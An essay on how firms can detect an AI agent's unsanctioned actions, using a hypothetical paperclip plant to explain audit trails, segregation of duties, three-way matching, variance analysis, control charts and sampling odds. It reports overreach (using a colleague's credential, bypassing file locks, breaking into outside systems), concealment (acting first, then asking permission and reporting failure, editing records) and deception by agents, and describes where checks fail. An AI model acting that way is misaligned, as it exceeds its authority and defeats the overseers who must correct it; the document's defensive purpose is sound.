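# Audit trails, cross-department checks and human review as ways of detecting an AI's unsanctioned actions

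## What counts as an unsanctioned action, and who in a company could notice one

Internal controls are the arrangements that keep an organisation's money, goods and machines under the control of the right people. A manager approves a purchase, a bookkeeper compares the ledger with the bank statement, an inspector measures a sample of the product, and an auditor goes through the records months later. Firms built these arrangements around human employees, who make mistakes, exceed their authority and sometimes steal. Many firms now give part of the same work to AI agents, which are AI systems that produce text and also take actions through tools, such as placing orders or running commands. Checks that work on clerks and buyers may not work on these agents.

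A hypothetical plant buys steel wire by the coil, bends it into paperclips, boxes them and sells them to stationers. One AI agent forecasts demand, orders the wire, schedules the machines and releases payments to suppliers. It works alongside a purchasing manager, a small finance team, a quality inspector and the machine operators.

The image comes from a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In it, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible resists every attempt to change that goal and turns first the earth, then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

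A natural response is that somebody in the firm would notice long before that. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that existing institutional controls, "from financial controls to safety regulations", create several layers of protection against an AI that acts disastrously against its owners' intent. They add that a system that took commands too literally would fail in minor jobs first and never get near the consequential ones. But they do not go through a firm department by department, and the existence of these layers does not show how often they work. The economist Joshua Gans doubts Bostrom's ending for a different reason. He argues that a superintelligent AI would hesitate to switch on a more powerful successor that it could not control.

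The plant's agent needs no superintelligence to cause trouble. It can already spend money.

### What makes an action unsanctioned

An unsanctioned action is an action by an AI system that the people responsible for it did not authorise and would not have authorised if asked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used the word in its *Incident Report* (2026) for 19 actions that agents took on the live internet, some against real people, during a test of hacking skill. Nobody had specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, so a definition that covered only broken instructions would leave those actions out. The definition excludes actions that people would have authorised if asked, such as the plant's agent moving a delivery from Tuesday to Wednesday when nobody minds the change.

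The test "would not have authorised if asked" is awkward to apply afterwards, because a manager who likes the result may decide that the answer would have been yes. In *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of 18 AI incidents, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) reject outcome as the criterion, partly because nobody knows the outcome at the time when the action has to be prevented. It is more sensible to ask the responsible person before the result is known.

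Whether an action is sanctioned also depends on who has the authority to permit it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) includes a test in which a procurement manager orders a purchasing agent to use a cheap vendor that lacks a required certificate, and promises to deal with any objection from the legal department. An agent that obeys is following a human superior's instruction, but the manager may have had no authority to waive the rule. In that case, the manager breached the rule first and the agent carried out the breach. Lemieux and Abouzeid address this by naming, for every incident, the rule and the party that holds it, since a user, a developer and an outside firm can disagree about the same act.

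Objecting openly is not an unsanctioned action. Anthropic instructs its Claude models to prefer raising concerns, seeking clarification or declining to proceed over taking drastic steps on their own. The plant's agent would be objecting openly if it declined to pay an invoice that looked fraudulent and told finance why, but moving the money to another account for safekeeping would be an unsanctioned action, even if the invoice was a fraud.

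### Mistake, overreach and concealment

Unsanctioned actions come in three kinds, and they leave different traces.

In a mistake, the agent gets a fact or an instruction wrong and acts on it. For example, the plant's agent reads a forecast in boxes as a forecast in cartons and orders ten times the wire. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a real agent that took the word "continue" as permission to install software. A person stopped it after 12 minutes, but nobody knew the full damage until days later. The records of a mistake are usually complete and accurate. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that many errors show themselves "because the books stop balancing". A payment with an extra digit is one such error. In the wire example, though, the order, the delivery note and the invoice all agree, so the books balance and only someone who knows how much wire the plant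 needs will notice the mistake.

Overreach is action beyond the agent's authority in pursuit of the task it was given. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, call it overeagerness and distinguish it from scheming and sabotage, in which a model pursues goals that diverge from the user's. They cut off 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents partway through, then had a second AI system play the user and steer the work into situations that tempted the agent to overreach. In one situation, the system rejected the agent's own credential while a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. In another, the agent had to change a file that was locked against editing. In a third, the user asked questions without requesting any change.

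Across three models and 900 trials, the rate of overstepping ranged from 1 to 94 per cent and depended more on the situation than on the model. Agents used the colleague's credential in only 1 to 6 per cent of trials. When the researchers added a written ban on bypassing the file lock, two models stopped doing it entirely, but the third, Kimi K3, continued. These were coding tasks, so the rates may not apply to buying wire.

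The trace that overreach leaves depends on which limit the agent exceeded. If the plant's agent reaches its spending limit and places an order under the purchasing manager's login, the order is recorded under the wrong name, and anyone reading the records will look for a human culprit. If it hands the machine schedule to a second agent and also gives that agent payment rights, the trace is a new entry in the list of permissions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classes this as unsanctioned delegation, which includes passing work on with broader access than the agent had. Some overreach moves neither money nor goods. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on supervising agents, counted it as overreach when an agent read a user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. The plant's agent might similarly open the payroll files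 to improve its forecast of overtime. Finance would find every account in order, and only the file access log would show what the agent had done.

An action is concealed when the agent also leaves a false or incomplete account of it. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a pattern in which an agent acts first, then asks for permission as if it had not yet acted. When the person refuses, the agent reports that it could not complete the job. The approver has seen a routine request, and only the computing environment's log contains the completed action. At the plant, the purchasing manager would refuse an order for extra wire and the agent would confirm that it had not ordered any, but a lorry would later deliver the wire. A disagreement between two records can reveal the concealment, but only if the agent does not write both. Supplier confirmations, bank statements and weighbridge tickets are useful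 for this because other people produce them.

Deception suggests a motive, but the motive is often hard to find. *Trilemma* (2026), an experiment in which agents had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, found that by the time an agent sent a deceptive message, it had usually reasoned its way out of describing the message as deceptive. Software that scans an agent's written reasoning for a stated intent to deceive would have missed most of these cases. It is safer to classify an action as deceptive when the agent's account doesn't match what happened, because an outsider can check that. The kinds of unsanctioned action also overlap. In AISI's most serious case, an agent overreached to finish its task and, when someone challenged it in public, edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

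### The vocabulary of checks

Auditors have established terms for most of what follows. A convenient source for them is *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, writes for federal managers.

A preventive check can stop an action before it takes effect, as when the plant's bank rejects any payment above a set sum without a human signature. A detective check finds an action after it has happened, as when a storekeeper counts the coils at the end of the month and compares the total with the stock record. GAO tells managers to consider preventive checks first, because they are generally more cost-efficient, and to strengthen and speed up detective checks where prevention is not possible. A monthly count is slow for a firm whose agent can place an order in seconds, and GAO says the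 value of a detective check depends on how promptly somebody corrects what it finds.

Segregation of duties is the rule that no single person or system may request, approve, carry out and record the same transaction. *Who Can Say No?* illustrates this with two officers who must turn two keys at the same moment, with the keys too far apart for one person to reach both. The paperclip plant breaks the rule from the start, because the agent that decides how much wire to buy also orders it and pays for it. To follow the rule, the firm would need a person, or a system the agent does not control, to make at least the payment.

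An audit trail is a dated record of who or what took each action, and on whose authority, that lets a reader reconstruct what happened. For one coil of wire, it would include the forecast, the order, the account that placed it, the approval, the delivery and the payment. If the approval is missing, the trail still has some use because an auditor can ask about the gap.

Human review is a person's examination of an AI system's proposed or completed actions. It can prevent an action when the purchasing manager reads a draft order and can refuse it. If the manager first sees the order in a list of last week's purchases, the most they can do is return the wire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that they have to supervise the work while it runs. At the plant, for example, inspecting a box of good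 paperclips would not show whose login was used to buy the wire.

Every check makes two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. Finance raises a false alarm if it holds up a large wire order that the sales manager had requested for the start of the school year. If all the paperwork agrees, finance may also miss a problem and pay for wire the plant never needed. Misses are harder to count, since a firm learns of one only through some other check. For example, Lemieux and Abouzeid relate that Anthropic's first scan of its own test records missed one of four incidents in which its models had reached real systems, and that a later review found it. False alarms delay work, and an agent can add to the delay by asking for confirmation when the answer is obvious, which *Babysitting AI Agents* lists as a failure in its own right.

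### Who is in a position to notice

No one at the plant sees the whole of what the agent does. Each group has its own window.

| Who | What they see |
|---|---|
| Purchasing | Orders, prices and suppliers, against what the plant normally buys |
| Finance | Invoices, payments and cash, against the budget |
| Quality control | Measurements of the wire and of finished clips |
| IT security | Logins, permissions, file access and data leaving the network |
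| Internal auditors | Samples of any department's records, and whether its checks took place |
| External auditors | The year's accounts and the evidence behind them |
| Colleagues | Coils in the aisle, machines running at odd hours, messages that do not sound right |
| Suppliers | Orders of unusual size or timing, and changes to payment details |
| Customers | Late, wrong or faulty deliveries, and bills they did not expect |

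The last two rows matter more than a firm's organisation chart would suggest. In the AISI case, the Institute's security monitoring raised the first alarm, but an outside software maintainer refused the agent's malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a safe, isolated environment. Outsiders hold records that the agent did not write, and they have no stake in believing that the firm's new system works. External auditors are more likely to have independent records than to be free of such a stake, because the firm pays them. *Who Can Say No?* cites the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor millions while the auditor approved its accounts.

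### From a signal to a decision

For a company to notice an unsanctioned action, there has to be a signal, someone has to see it, and then someone with authority has to understand what it means and act.

Suppose that on a Monday the plant's stock system reports wire as 40 per cent over plan. Nobody opens the report until Friday, when a clerk reads it, assumes the surplus is for a rush order and files it. The following Thursday the head of finance, who can suspend the agent's account, finds that there was no rush order and suspends the account. People could reasonably give any of these three days as the date the company noticed. Detection delay is the time between an unsanctioned action and the moment someone responsible recognises it as one, so here it ends on the Thursday.

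Oversight has failed at different steps in real cases. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security software combined the first signs into a coherent warning but did not rank it as critical or alert the staff on call. At OpenAI, a team had observed problematic behaviour by agents as early as late May, but its warning did not get an adequate response. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who recount both failures, therefore record when and to whom an action was visible separately from whether an accountable human could have overruled it at the time.

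AISI's staff, by contrast, began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and had shut down every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nearly all of that delay came before anyone had a signal to review. AISI is now adding monitoring of tests as they run. OpenAI's problem in May came later in the process, when people who had noticed something could not get it stopped. Its responders must now pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes.

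## How purchasing, finance and quality control would flag a misbehaving production system

A firm usually catches a bad purchase because two records disagree. What staff at the paperclip plant can notice about its agent therefore depends on which records people compare and who wrote them. A monthly wire order passes through eight steps, from the request to the stock count, and staff can compare records at each step.

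### One order, step by step

At this plant the agent writes the request, a job that a production planner does in many firms. It uses its own forecast of demand to state how much wire the plant needs. The purchasing manager can compare that amount with the month's sales orders, which come from customers.

Before approving the agent's request, the manager compares it with the budget, which the finance team wrote. The agent then sends the supplier a purchase order, which commits the firm to buy. The agent writes both the request and the order, but the manager signs the approval, which states a quantity. Anyone who compares the order with the approval would see if the agent had ordered more than the manager allowed.

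When the lorry arrives, the storekeeper weighs the coils of wire and writes a receiving note for comparison with the purchase order. Some organisations don't tell the storekeeper how much wire was ordered, so the storekeeper has to weigh it to fill in the form. *Purchasing and Receiving* (Soja, Abinette and Slaughter, 2019) calls this blind receiving.

The best-known check in purchasing is the three-way match, in which finance compares the purchase order, the receiving note and the invoice before paying. If the supplier bills for ten tonnes but the storekeeper weighed eight, the match fails and finance holds the payment. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* adds the original request as a fourth document. It also forbids giving one employee the authority to issue the order, match the documents and authorise the payment.

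Many organisations leave the matching to software. An audit checklist from the University of Toledo includes checks on whether computer routines approve an invoice when all the data agree exactly, and whether they list deliveries that have waited too long for an invoice. The Palm Beach County Clerk and Comptroller's *Three-Way Match Process* notes that for the match to work, people have to enter all three records on time and in enough detail. A vague purchase order, such as one for "wire, one lot", would match almost any delivery.

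The payment should match the approved invoice. At this plant the agent releases the money, so the useful outside record is the bank's statement, which a bookkeeper compares with the cash entries in the ledger. AGA, an association of government accountants, advises that whoever prepares cheques should neither sign them nor reconcile the account.

The ledger entry adds the cost to the month's spending on wire, and finance compares that total with its budget. Finally, the storekeeper counts the coils, and the count is compared with a stock record that software updates from the receiving notes and the machines' usage.

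### An order for 14 tonnes

The plant makes 10 million one-gram clips a month, or 10 tonnes, and another 0.2 tonnes ends up as scrap, so it needs 10.2 tonnes of wire. One month the agent orders 14 tonnes, and the purchasing manager approves the order because the agent's forecast shows rising demand.

The agent orders 14 tonnes of wire, the storekeeper weighs 14 tonnes on delivery and the supplier invoices for 14 tonnes, so the three-way match passes. This is the correct result, because the match is meant to stop the firm paying for goods it did not order or did not receive. The storekeeper and the supplier are independent of the agent, but both were responding to its order, so their agreement shows that the supplier delivered what the agent asked for but is no evidence that the plant needed the wire.

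Georgia's fourth document would help only if someone other than the agent had written the request. If the production manager had asked for 10.2 tonnes, the order would have failed the comparison before it reached the supplier.

The budget comparison does better. Finance allowed for 10.2 tonnes and the plant bought 14, which is 37 per cent too much. At a price of £1,000 a tonne, the overspend is £3,800. Accountants call such a difference a variance and split it into a part due to quantity and a part due to price:

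- quantity variance = (quantity bought − quantity expected) × budgeted price
- price variance = (price paid − budgeted price) × quantity bought

Separating the price variance from the quantity variance matters when prices move. If the price of wire had fallen to £730 a tonne, the 14 tonnes would have cost £10,220 against a budget of £10,200. Comparing totals would have shown a difference of only £20, but the quantity variance would still have been £3,800.

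This check depends on where finance gets the expected quantity. If finance recalculates its budget each month from the agent's forecast, and the agent forecasts sales of 13.7 million clips, the budget rises to 14 tonnes and the variance disappears. Finance needs to take the expected quantity from the sales team's order book or fix it before the month begins.

Budget comparisons can also expose omissions, which leave no documents to match. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) describes an accounting team whose AI estimated monthly costs from past invoices. (COSO is a committee sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations.) When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the AI stopped recording the monthly cost. The team found the gap in its month-end variance analysis, but the correction delayed the closing of the books and contributed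 to an adjustment the following month. COSO presents this as a teaching example and names no firm, so it illustrates how the check works but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

A variance of 37 per cent shows that the plant bought too much wire. To find out where the wire went, the plant needs a material balance, which tests whether opening stock plus deliveries, minus what the machines used and scrapped, equals closing stock. If the month began with one tonne in the store, the sum in tonnes is:

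1.0 + 14.0 − 10.0 − 0.2 = 4.8

If the storekeeper counts 4.8 tonnes, the surplus wire is still in the store and the plant has only tied up money in it. If the count is one tonne, 3.8 tonnes are missing from the store. The manager should next check the warehouse, where the opening boxes of clips plus boxes made, minus boxes sold, should equal the boxes on the shelves. At the usual rate of scrap, 3.8 tonnes of wire makes about 3.7 million clips, so a surplus that size would be easy to notice. If there are no extra clips, the wire has left the site and the manager should check the gate records.

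A weighbridge accurate to one per cent can be out by 140 kilograms on a 14-tonne delivery, so the balance cannot distinguish a smaller loss from a weighing error. The balance also needs a scrap figure from a source other than the agent, such as the scrap merchant's receipt.

A firm can also miss errors if it balances its records only for the company as a whole. *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (Chaudhry and Saxena, 2026) describes a financial group whose AI matched transactions between its subsidiaries at out-of-date exchange rates. This overstated one subsidiary's books by $12 million and understated another's by the same amount. The errors cancelled out in the group's combined accounts, so the mistake emerged only when the subsidiaries prepared their own. A paperclip firm with two plants could miss 3.8 tonnes in the same way if it added their stocks together.

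The budget comparison and the stock count both happen only at the end of the month. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends monitoring the number and size of an AI's transactions and how often people override it. As a simple version of this, the plant could hold any month's wire order above 11 tonnes until someone in finance has spoken to the sales team. That would stop the 14-tonne order before it cost anything.

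### Thinner wire

Suppose the agent tries to save money instead, and orders wire 5 per cent thinner than the specification. The weight of a length of wire is proportional to the square of its diameter, so each clip now weighs 0.90 grams and the month's requirement falls from 10.2 tonnes to 9.2. The order, delivery and invoice all match, because all three are for the thinner wire. Finance sees wire costs about a tenth under budget, but a team that investigates only overspending will not look into the difference.

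The material balance might give a hint. If the stock software deducts one gram for every clip, it will deduct about a tonne more than the machines used, so the storekeeper will count about a tonne more than the record shows. But people worry less about a surplus than a shortage, and the most likely explanation is a mistake in last month's count.

The quality inspector is in a much better position to notice a change because the inspector weighs finished clips. A clip that weighs 0.90 grams instead of one needs an explanation, even if finance welcomes the savings. A smaller change could be lost in the ordinary variation between clips, a problem that control charts deal with.

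### How long a control chart takes

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at its normal average and a limit on either side. Walter Shewhart introduced the technique in 1924. The limits are usually three standard deviations from the centre line. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results scatter around their average. A point outside the limits means the process has probably changed.

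A point can also fall outside the control limits by chance. When measurements follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, about 0.27 per cent of points fall outside three-sigma limits even though nothing has changed. The average number of points until a signal, called the average run length, is one divided by the probability that a point falls outside the limits. For an unchanged process, this is 1/0.0027, or about one false alarm in every 370 points.

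If the average moves by one sigma, it lies two sigma from the nearer limit, and the chance that a point falls outside the limits rises to about 2.3 per cent. The first signal then takes about 44 points on average. About half the time it comes within 30 points, but one time in ten it takes more than 100.

If sigma for the weight of a clip is 0.02 grams, the 5 per cent thinner wire shifts the average weight by about five sigma, and the first or second clip the inspector weighs will almost certainly fall outside the limits. Wire only 1 per cent thinner gives clips of 0.98 grams, a shift of one sigma. The plant's machines run 200 hours a month and together make 50,000 clips an hour. If the inspector weighs one clip an hour, the plant will on average make 2.2 million thin clips, more than a fifth of the month's output, before the chart gives a signal. False alarms are rare, at about one every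 two months.

Statisticians have faster charts for small shifts. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares the ordinary chart with a cumulative sum, or cusum, chart, which adds up small deviations instead of judging each point alone. To detect a rise, the inspector keeps a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + deviation − 0.5)

The deviation is the distance of the latest point above the centre line, measured in sigmas. The alarm sounds when the total passes five. A second total tracks deviations below the line in the same way. If clips are on average one sigma too light, the second total grows by about half a unit per clip and passes five after about ten clips.

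| Shift in the average | Ordinary chart: average points to a signal | Cusum chart: average points to a signal |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 sigma | 155 | 38 |
| 1 sigma | 44 | 10 |
| 2 sigma | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 sigma | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For the slightly thin wire, a cusum chart cuts the average number of bad clips from 2.2 million to about 520,000, with fewer false alarms. It is a little slower to detect large shifts, so inspectors often run it alongside the ordinary chart, according to the chapter. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, found a similar advantage for a chart that averages past points, giving the newest the most weight. With both charts set to one false alarm in 500 points, the weighted chart took 10.9 points on average to detect a one-sigma shift, and the ordinary chart took 54.6.

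The inspector could also weigh five clips an hour instead of one and plot their average. Averages vary less than single weights, so the chart would show the same shift after about 4.5 hours, by which time the plant would have made about 225,000 clips.

Inspectors can also keep the ordinary chart and react to more patterns on it, such as a long run of points on one side of the centre line, but this causes more false alarms. SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL*, a calculation by a statistics software company, shows that with all eight standard tests switched on, a one-sigma shift is detected after about 9.7 points, but false alarms come every 88.5 points instead of every 370. An inspector who stops the machines twice a month because of false alarms may soon start to ignore the chart.

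However quickly a chart responds, it can miss a fault if it tracks the wrong property. A chart of clip length, for example, would not move if the wire got thinner. Automated plants have a further problem, because their software often uses cusum signals to adjust the machines directly. If the software responded to light clips by cutting longer pieces of wire, the weight would return to one gram, but the clips would be long and flimsy. The inspector should therefore see every signal, including those the software has already responded to.

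### Machines and computers at other work

An agent can also misuse what the firm already owns. For example, it might take over the design office's computers at night, without authorisation, to test thousands of machine schedules. Purchasing would have no order or delivery to compare, and quality control would find nothing wrong with the clips.

Signs of unsanctioned work appear in running time, energy use and traffic. Running time is the best sign for the bending machines because staff can calculate what it should be. Each of the plant's five machines makes 10,000 clips an hour, so the 10 million clips that reached the warehouse should have taken 1,000 machine-hours. If the hour meters add up to 1,300, the other 300 hours produced no clips that reached the warehouse. Those hours could have gone to repairs and test runs, or to a job for someone else. An operator who was on shift can probably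 tell which.

Computer use is harder to check, because a count of finished goods doesn't show how long the computers should have run. The electricity company's bill is an independent but coarse record. Computers that draw an extra kilowatt around the clock add 720 kilowatt-hours a month. In a plant that uses 40,000, that is less than 2 per cent, and a cold week could add more. A separate meter on the design office, where normal use might be 2,000 kilowatt-hours, would show a 36 per cent increase. If the agent rents computing power from outside, the provider's invoice shows the quantity, but it will match the agent's order, just as the wire invoice did.

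IT security can check how much data moves over the network, when, and where it goes. A large transfer to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning is worth a phone call. The schedule tests might cause almost no traffic, because the work stays on the office computers. None of these measurements shows why the machines were used, so someone has to ask who needed them.

### Records the agent does not write

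Each of these checks finds disagreements between records that different actors control. The table shows how this applies at the plant.

| Check | Independent record | What it would catch | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way match | Storekeeper's receiving note and supplier's invoice | Bills for wire that never came, or at the wrong price | Whether the plant needed the wire |
| Bank reconciliation | Bank's statement | Payments missing from the ledger | A correctly recorded payment for a pointless purchase |
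| Budget comparison | Sales team's order book | The extra 3.8 tonnes | Harmful changes that save money |
| Material balance | Physical count and scrap merchant's receipt | Wire that has piled up or gone missing | Losses smaller than the weighing error |
| Control chart | Inspector's own measurements | Thinner wire, worn tools | Any property that nobody measures |
| Machine hours | Hour meters and the count of boxed clips | Machines that run without producing clips | What the machines were doing |
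| Energy bill | Electricity company's meter | Large unexplained loads | Small loads in a big plant |
| Network traffic | IT department's own logs | Unusual transfers and destinations | Work that stays on one computer |

A firm can have fewer independent records than it seems to. If an AI reads a supplier's invoice and types the figures into the accounts, the match uses the AI's version of the invoice, not the supplier's. Chaudhry and Saxena describe a company whose AI misread a scanned fax and added a freight charge of $47,000 that was not on the original. The system approved the charge because it was below the limit for automatic posting and looked like a normal freight bill. Anyone who had looked at the fax would have seen the error at once, but the company found it six weeks later, in a quarterly review of its unpaid bills.

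The same goes for a receiving note that the agent fills in from the supplier's delivery message, or an hour meter whose readings it can edit. Controlling who can alter a record after the event is part of designing audit trails. Even before doing that, a firm can list its checks, note who creates each record being compared, and look for checks where the agent creates both records.

### When one agent holds several roles

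Segregation of duties is meant to keep one person from controlling every step of a purchase. The Mississippi Department of Finance and Administration, for instance, separates purchasing from both requesting and receiving. If a buyer orders too much, someone with a different job and a different view of the plant has a chance to object.

An agent that runs a whole process removes the chance for another department to notice a problem, even if nobody intended that. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Uniqus, warns that an agent coordinating the work can start, authorise and record a transaction, and also have custody of the asset, unless the system's design prevents it. A review of user accounts may not reveal this, because what an agent can do also depends on the tools it can call.

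At the plant, a single wrong belief about demand would affect the forecast, the request, the order and the release of payment. If finance asked why wire was 37 per cent over budget, the agent would probably be the one to answer, and it would cite its own forecast. It could do this without trying to hide anything. Uniqus calls this the self-review problem. An agent that prepares a reconciliation and also drafts the review of it is producing evidence about its own work. Chaudhry and Saxena, partners at Uniqus, would ban AI self-review from any process covered by American financial reporting law.

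COSO's guidance applies its 2013 internal control framework to eight things that generative AI does, including reading documents, processing transactions and coordinating workflows. COSO tells managers to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation. Its main addition on segregation of duties is that whoever can change the AI's settings should not also approve or review its outputs. In one example, an AI posts a reconciliation automatically only when its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold, and several people have to approve any change to that threshold.

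COSO's new guidance warns that an AI that routes work between people and systems can create hidden conflicts of duty. But it doesn't cover conventional segregation of duties in accounting systems, except to say that firms still need it. A firm that followed the new advice on settings but ignored the older rules could still have an agent that both orders the wire and pays for it.

KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) gives a reason why several agents may be no safer than one. People in a team naturally check each other because their outlooks differ, but if all the agents run on the same model, one flaw in it can affect them all. KPMG also suggests that an agent may accept another's faulty output because checking it is not part of its task.

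Most of these analysts have a commercial interest in the subject. KPMG, Deloitte, EY and PwC sell audits or advice on internal control, and Chaudhry and Saxena's paper has a section on how Uniqus can help. Their examples of failures involve unnamed companies, and they give no data on how often such failures happen. The commercial interest also shows in how they read COSO's guidance. EY, where one of the guidance's five authors works, presents it as "requiring real-time evidence of how AI shapes judgments". KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) says the guidance does not update the 2013 framework or set required controls. COSO's own text is closer to KPMG's reading, since it says documentation should be in proportion to the significance of each use.

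However, the central argument does not depend on trusting the firms, because anyone can list the agent's permissions and see whether it can both order and pay. These papers do not establish how much harm follows when it can do both.

### Splitting the roles again

A firm can divide the work again instead of giving one agent the forecast, the order and the payment. Uniqus recommends separating the agent that interprets documents from the one that posts entries, and letting neither change suppliers' bank details. It would use an independent program that follows fixed rules for the three-way match, and would require a separate authorisation before any money leaves the firm.

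At the plant, the sales team could supply the expected quantity, an agent could draft the order, a fixed program could compare the two, and someone in finance could release the payment. The order for 14 tonnes would fail the comparison with the expected 10.2 tonnes before the supplier saw it. These checks add very little work for one wire order a month. A small firm with thousands of payments might struggle to find enough people, and Uniqus accepts that smaller companies may combine some roles as long as somebody independent can challenge the result.

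The split may fail if its parts share a model or a source of data. Two agents on the same model may make the same mistake, and COSO suggests comparing outputs across independent models or against a fixed calculation. That helps if the fault lies in the model, but if both models read the same wrong forecast, both will pass 14 tonnes as reasonable. The checker needs different information, which at the plant means the order book.

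Splitting work among agents can also mean that nobody sees the whole transaction. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), a PwC article, describes a technology company with separate agents in four business systems. As deals closed, one agent recorded revenue, another bought outside services and another raised sales commissions. No agent had conflicting permissions, and every access review passed. But in 87 cases the company paid more in commission than it had earned on the deal. No control flagged the pattern for nine months, until an internal audit compared the margins by hand. The company is unnamed and may be a composite, but the same could happen at the plant. If one agent offers a stationer a discount, another pays extra for fast delivery of wire and a third schedules overtime, the plant could lose money on the order even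 though each agent stayed within its limits. Finance would find the loss only by calculating the profit on each order as a whole.

If a coordinating agent can reassign tasks or grant permissions, it can also undo the separation of duties. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a design in which software outside the agents enforces their permissions, pauses work for human approval and records what happened. The agents may reorganise their own work, but only within limits written down beforehand. A prototype demonstrates some of these mechanisms, which shows that such a separation is technically possible, though not yet that a finance department would run it well.

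Human approval is not an independent check if the approver relies on the AI's output. Under COSO's distinction, management relies on the AI if it approves a match after seeing only the AI's output, but not if someone repeats the match from the documents, for all the items or a sample. If the purchasing manager approves an order for 14 tonnes of wire based on the agent's forecast, nobody has independently checked how much wire the plant needs.

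Even a good split of duties would prevent only some of the plant's problems. It would stop the 14 tonnes. It would stop the thinner wire only if the request specified a diameter and someone other than the agent measured the coils on arrival. It would not prevent misuse of the design office's computers, because nobody requests, approves or pays for anything when an agent uses a machine the firm already owns. To prevent that misuse, the IT department has to restrict what the agent's account can run, and somebody has to read the meter to detect it.

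## The arithmetic of finding rare bad actions

Nobody at the paperclip plant has time to check everything the agent does. Suppose it takes 100,000 actions a month, counting every payment, schedule change, message and opened file. Checking each for five minutes would take more than 8,000 hours, or about 50 full-time jobs. The firm can check a sample, or use software to pick out suspicious actions for a person to review. Either way, the chance of finding an unsanctioned action depends on a few numbers. The plant's numbers are all illustrative, but a real firm could measure most of its own.

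### Checking a random sample

If a share p of the agent's actions is unsanctioned, a randomly chosen action is fine with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all fine with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one unsanctioned action is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one action in 1,000 is unsanctioned and the purchasing manager checks 300, the chance of finding at least one unsanctioned action is 26 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 checks, or 250 hours of work at five minutes each. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, applies the same calculation to food inspection and gives 2,995 samples for the same rate and probability.

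A reviewer can also see a bad action and approve it. If the manager recognises only 70 per cent of the bad actions they see, p in the formula falls from 0.001 to 0.0007, and the 26 per cent falls to 19 per cent.

| Share of actions that are unsanctioned | Chance of meeting one in 300 checks | Chance of recognising one, at 70% | Checks for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 59 |
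| 1 in 100 | 95% | 88% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 19% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 2% | about 30,000 |

The formula slightly understates the chance of finding a bad action when the sample is a large share of all actions. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a method for inspecting surfaces square by square, uses a version that corrects for this. With 10 bad actions among 100,000, the correction reduces the number of checks needed from 30,000 to about 26,000, which is still far too many.

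Random sampling works much better for finding common faults than rare ones. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that auditors question AI developers to check whether they understand work that AI did for them. If a quarter of the work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

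Many unsanctioned actions can go undetected even when a sample is clean. If the manager checks 300 actions and finds nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, which is 1,000 unsanctioned actions a month at this plant. A firm that runs only a small test of an agent before adopting it learns even less. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated runs of agents on routine office tasks. In many of the tasks, eight runs produced no damage, but the true damage rate could still be up to 37 per cent. In another task, the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, a firm that tried the task eight times would see no damage about a third of the time.

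It is also better for the manager to sample whole jobs, such as everything the agent did to fill one stationer's order, than single actions, even though each check takes longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model whose individual steps could each look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. A manager who samples single actions might read several of those steps and pass them all.

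### Looking where trouble is likely

Auditors rarely sample purely at random. In risk-based sampling, they check more of the items they think are likely to be wrong. Suppose 10 of the plant's 100,000 actions are unsanctioned, and 8 of them are among the 2,000 that involve new suppliers, night-time work or changes to permissions. If the manager takes all 300 checks from those 2,000, the chance that the sample includes at least one unsanctioned action rises from 3 per cent to about 70 per cent.

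The manager now has no chance of meeting the other two. Risk-based sampling directs reviewers to where people expect trouble, but an AI agent may cause trouble that nobody expected. Past records are only a partial guide. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) analyses a purchasing log of 1.6 million events and finds that more than 12 per cent of the activity was in combinations of situation and action with fewer than 1,000 past examples. Any risk score built on that log would have little evidence for those combinations.

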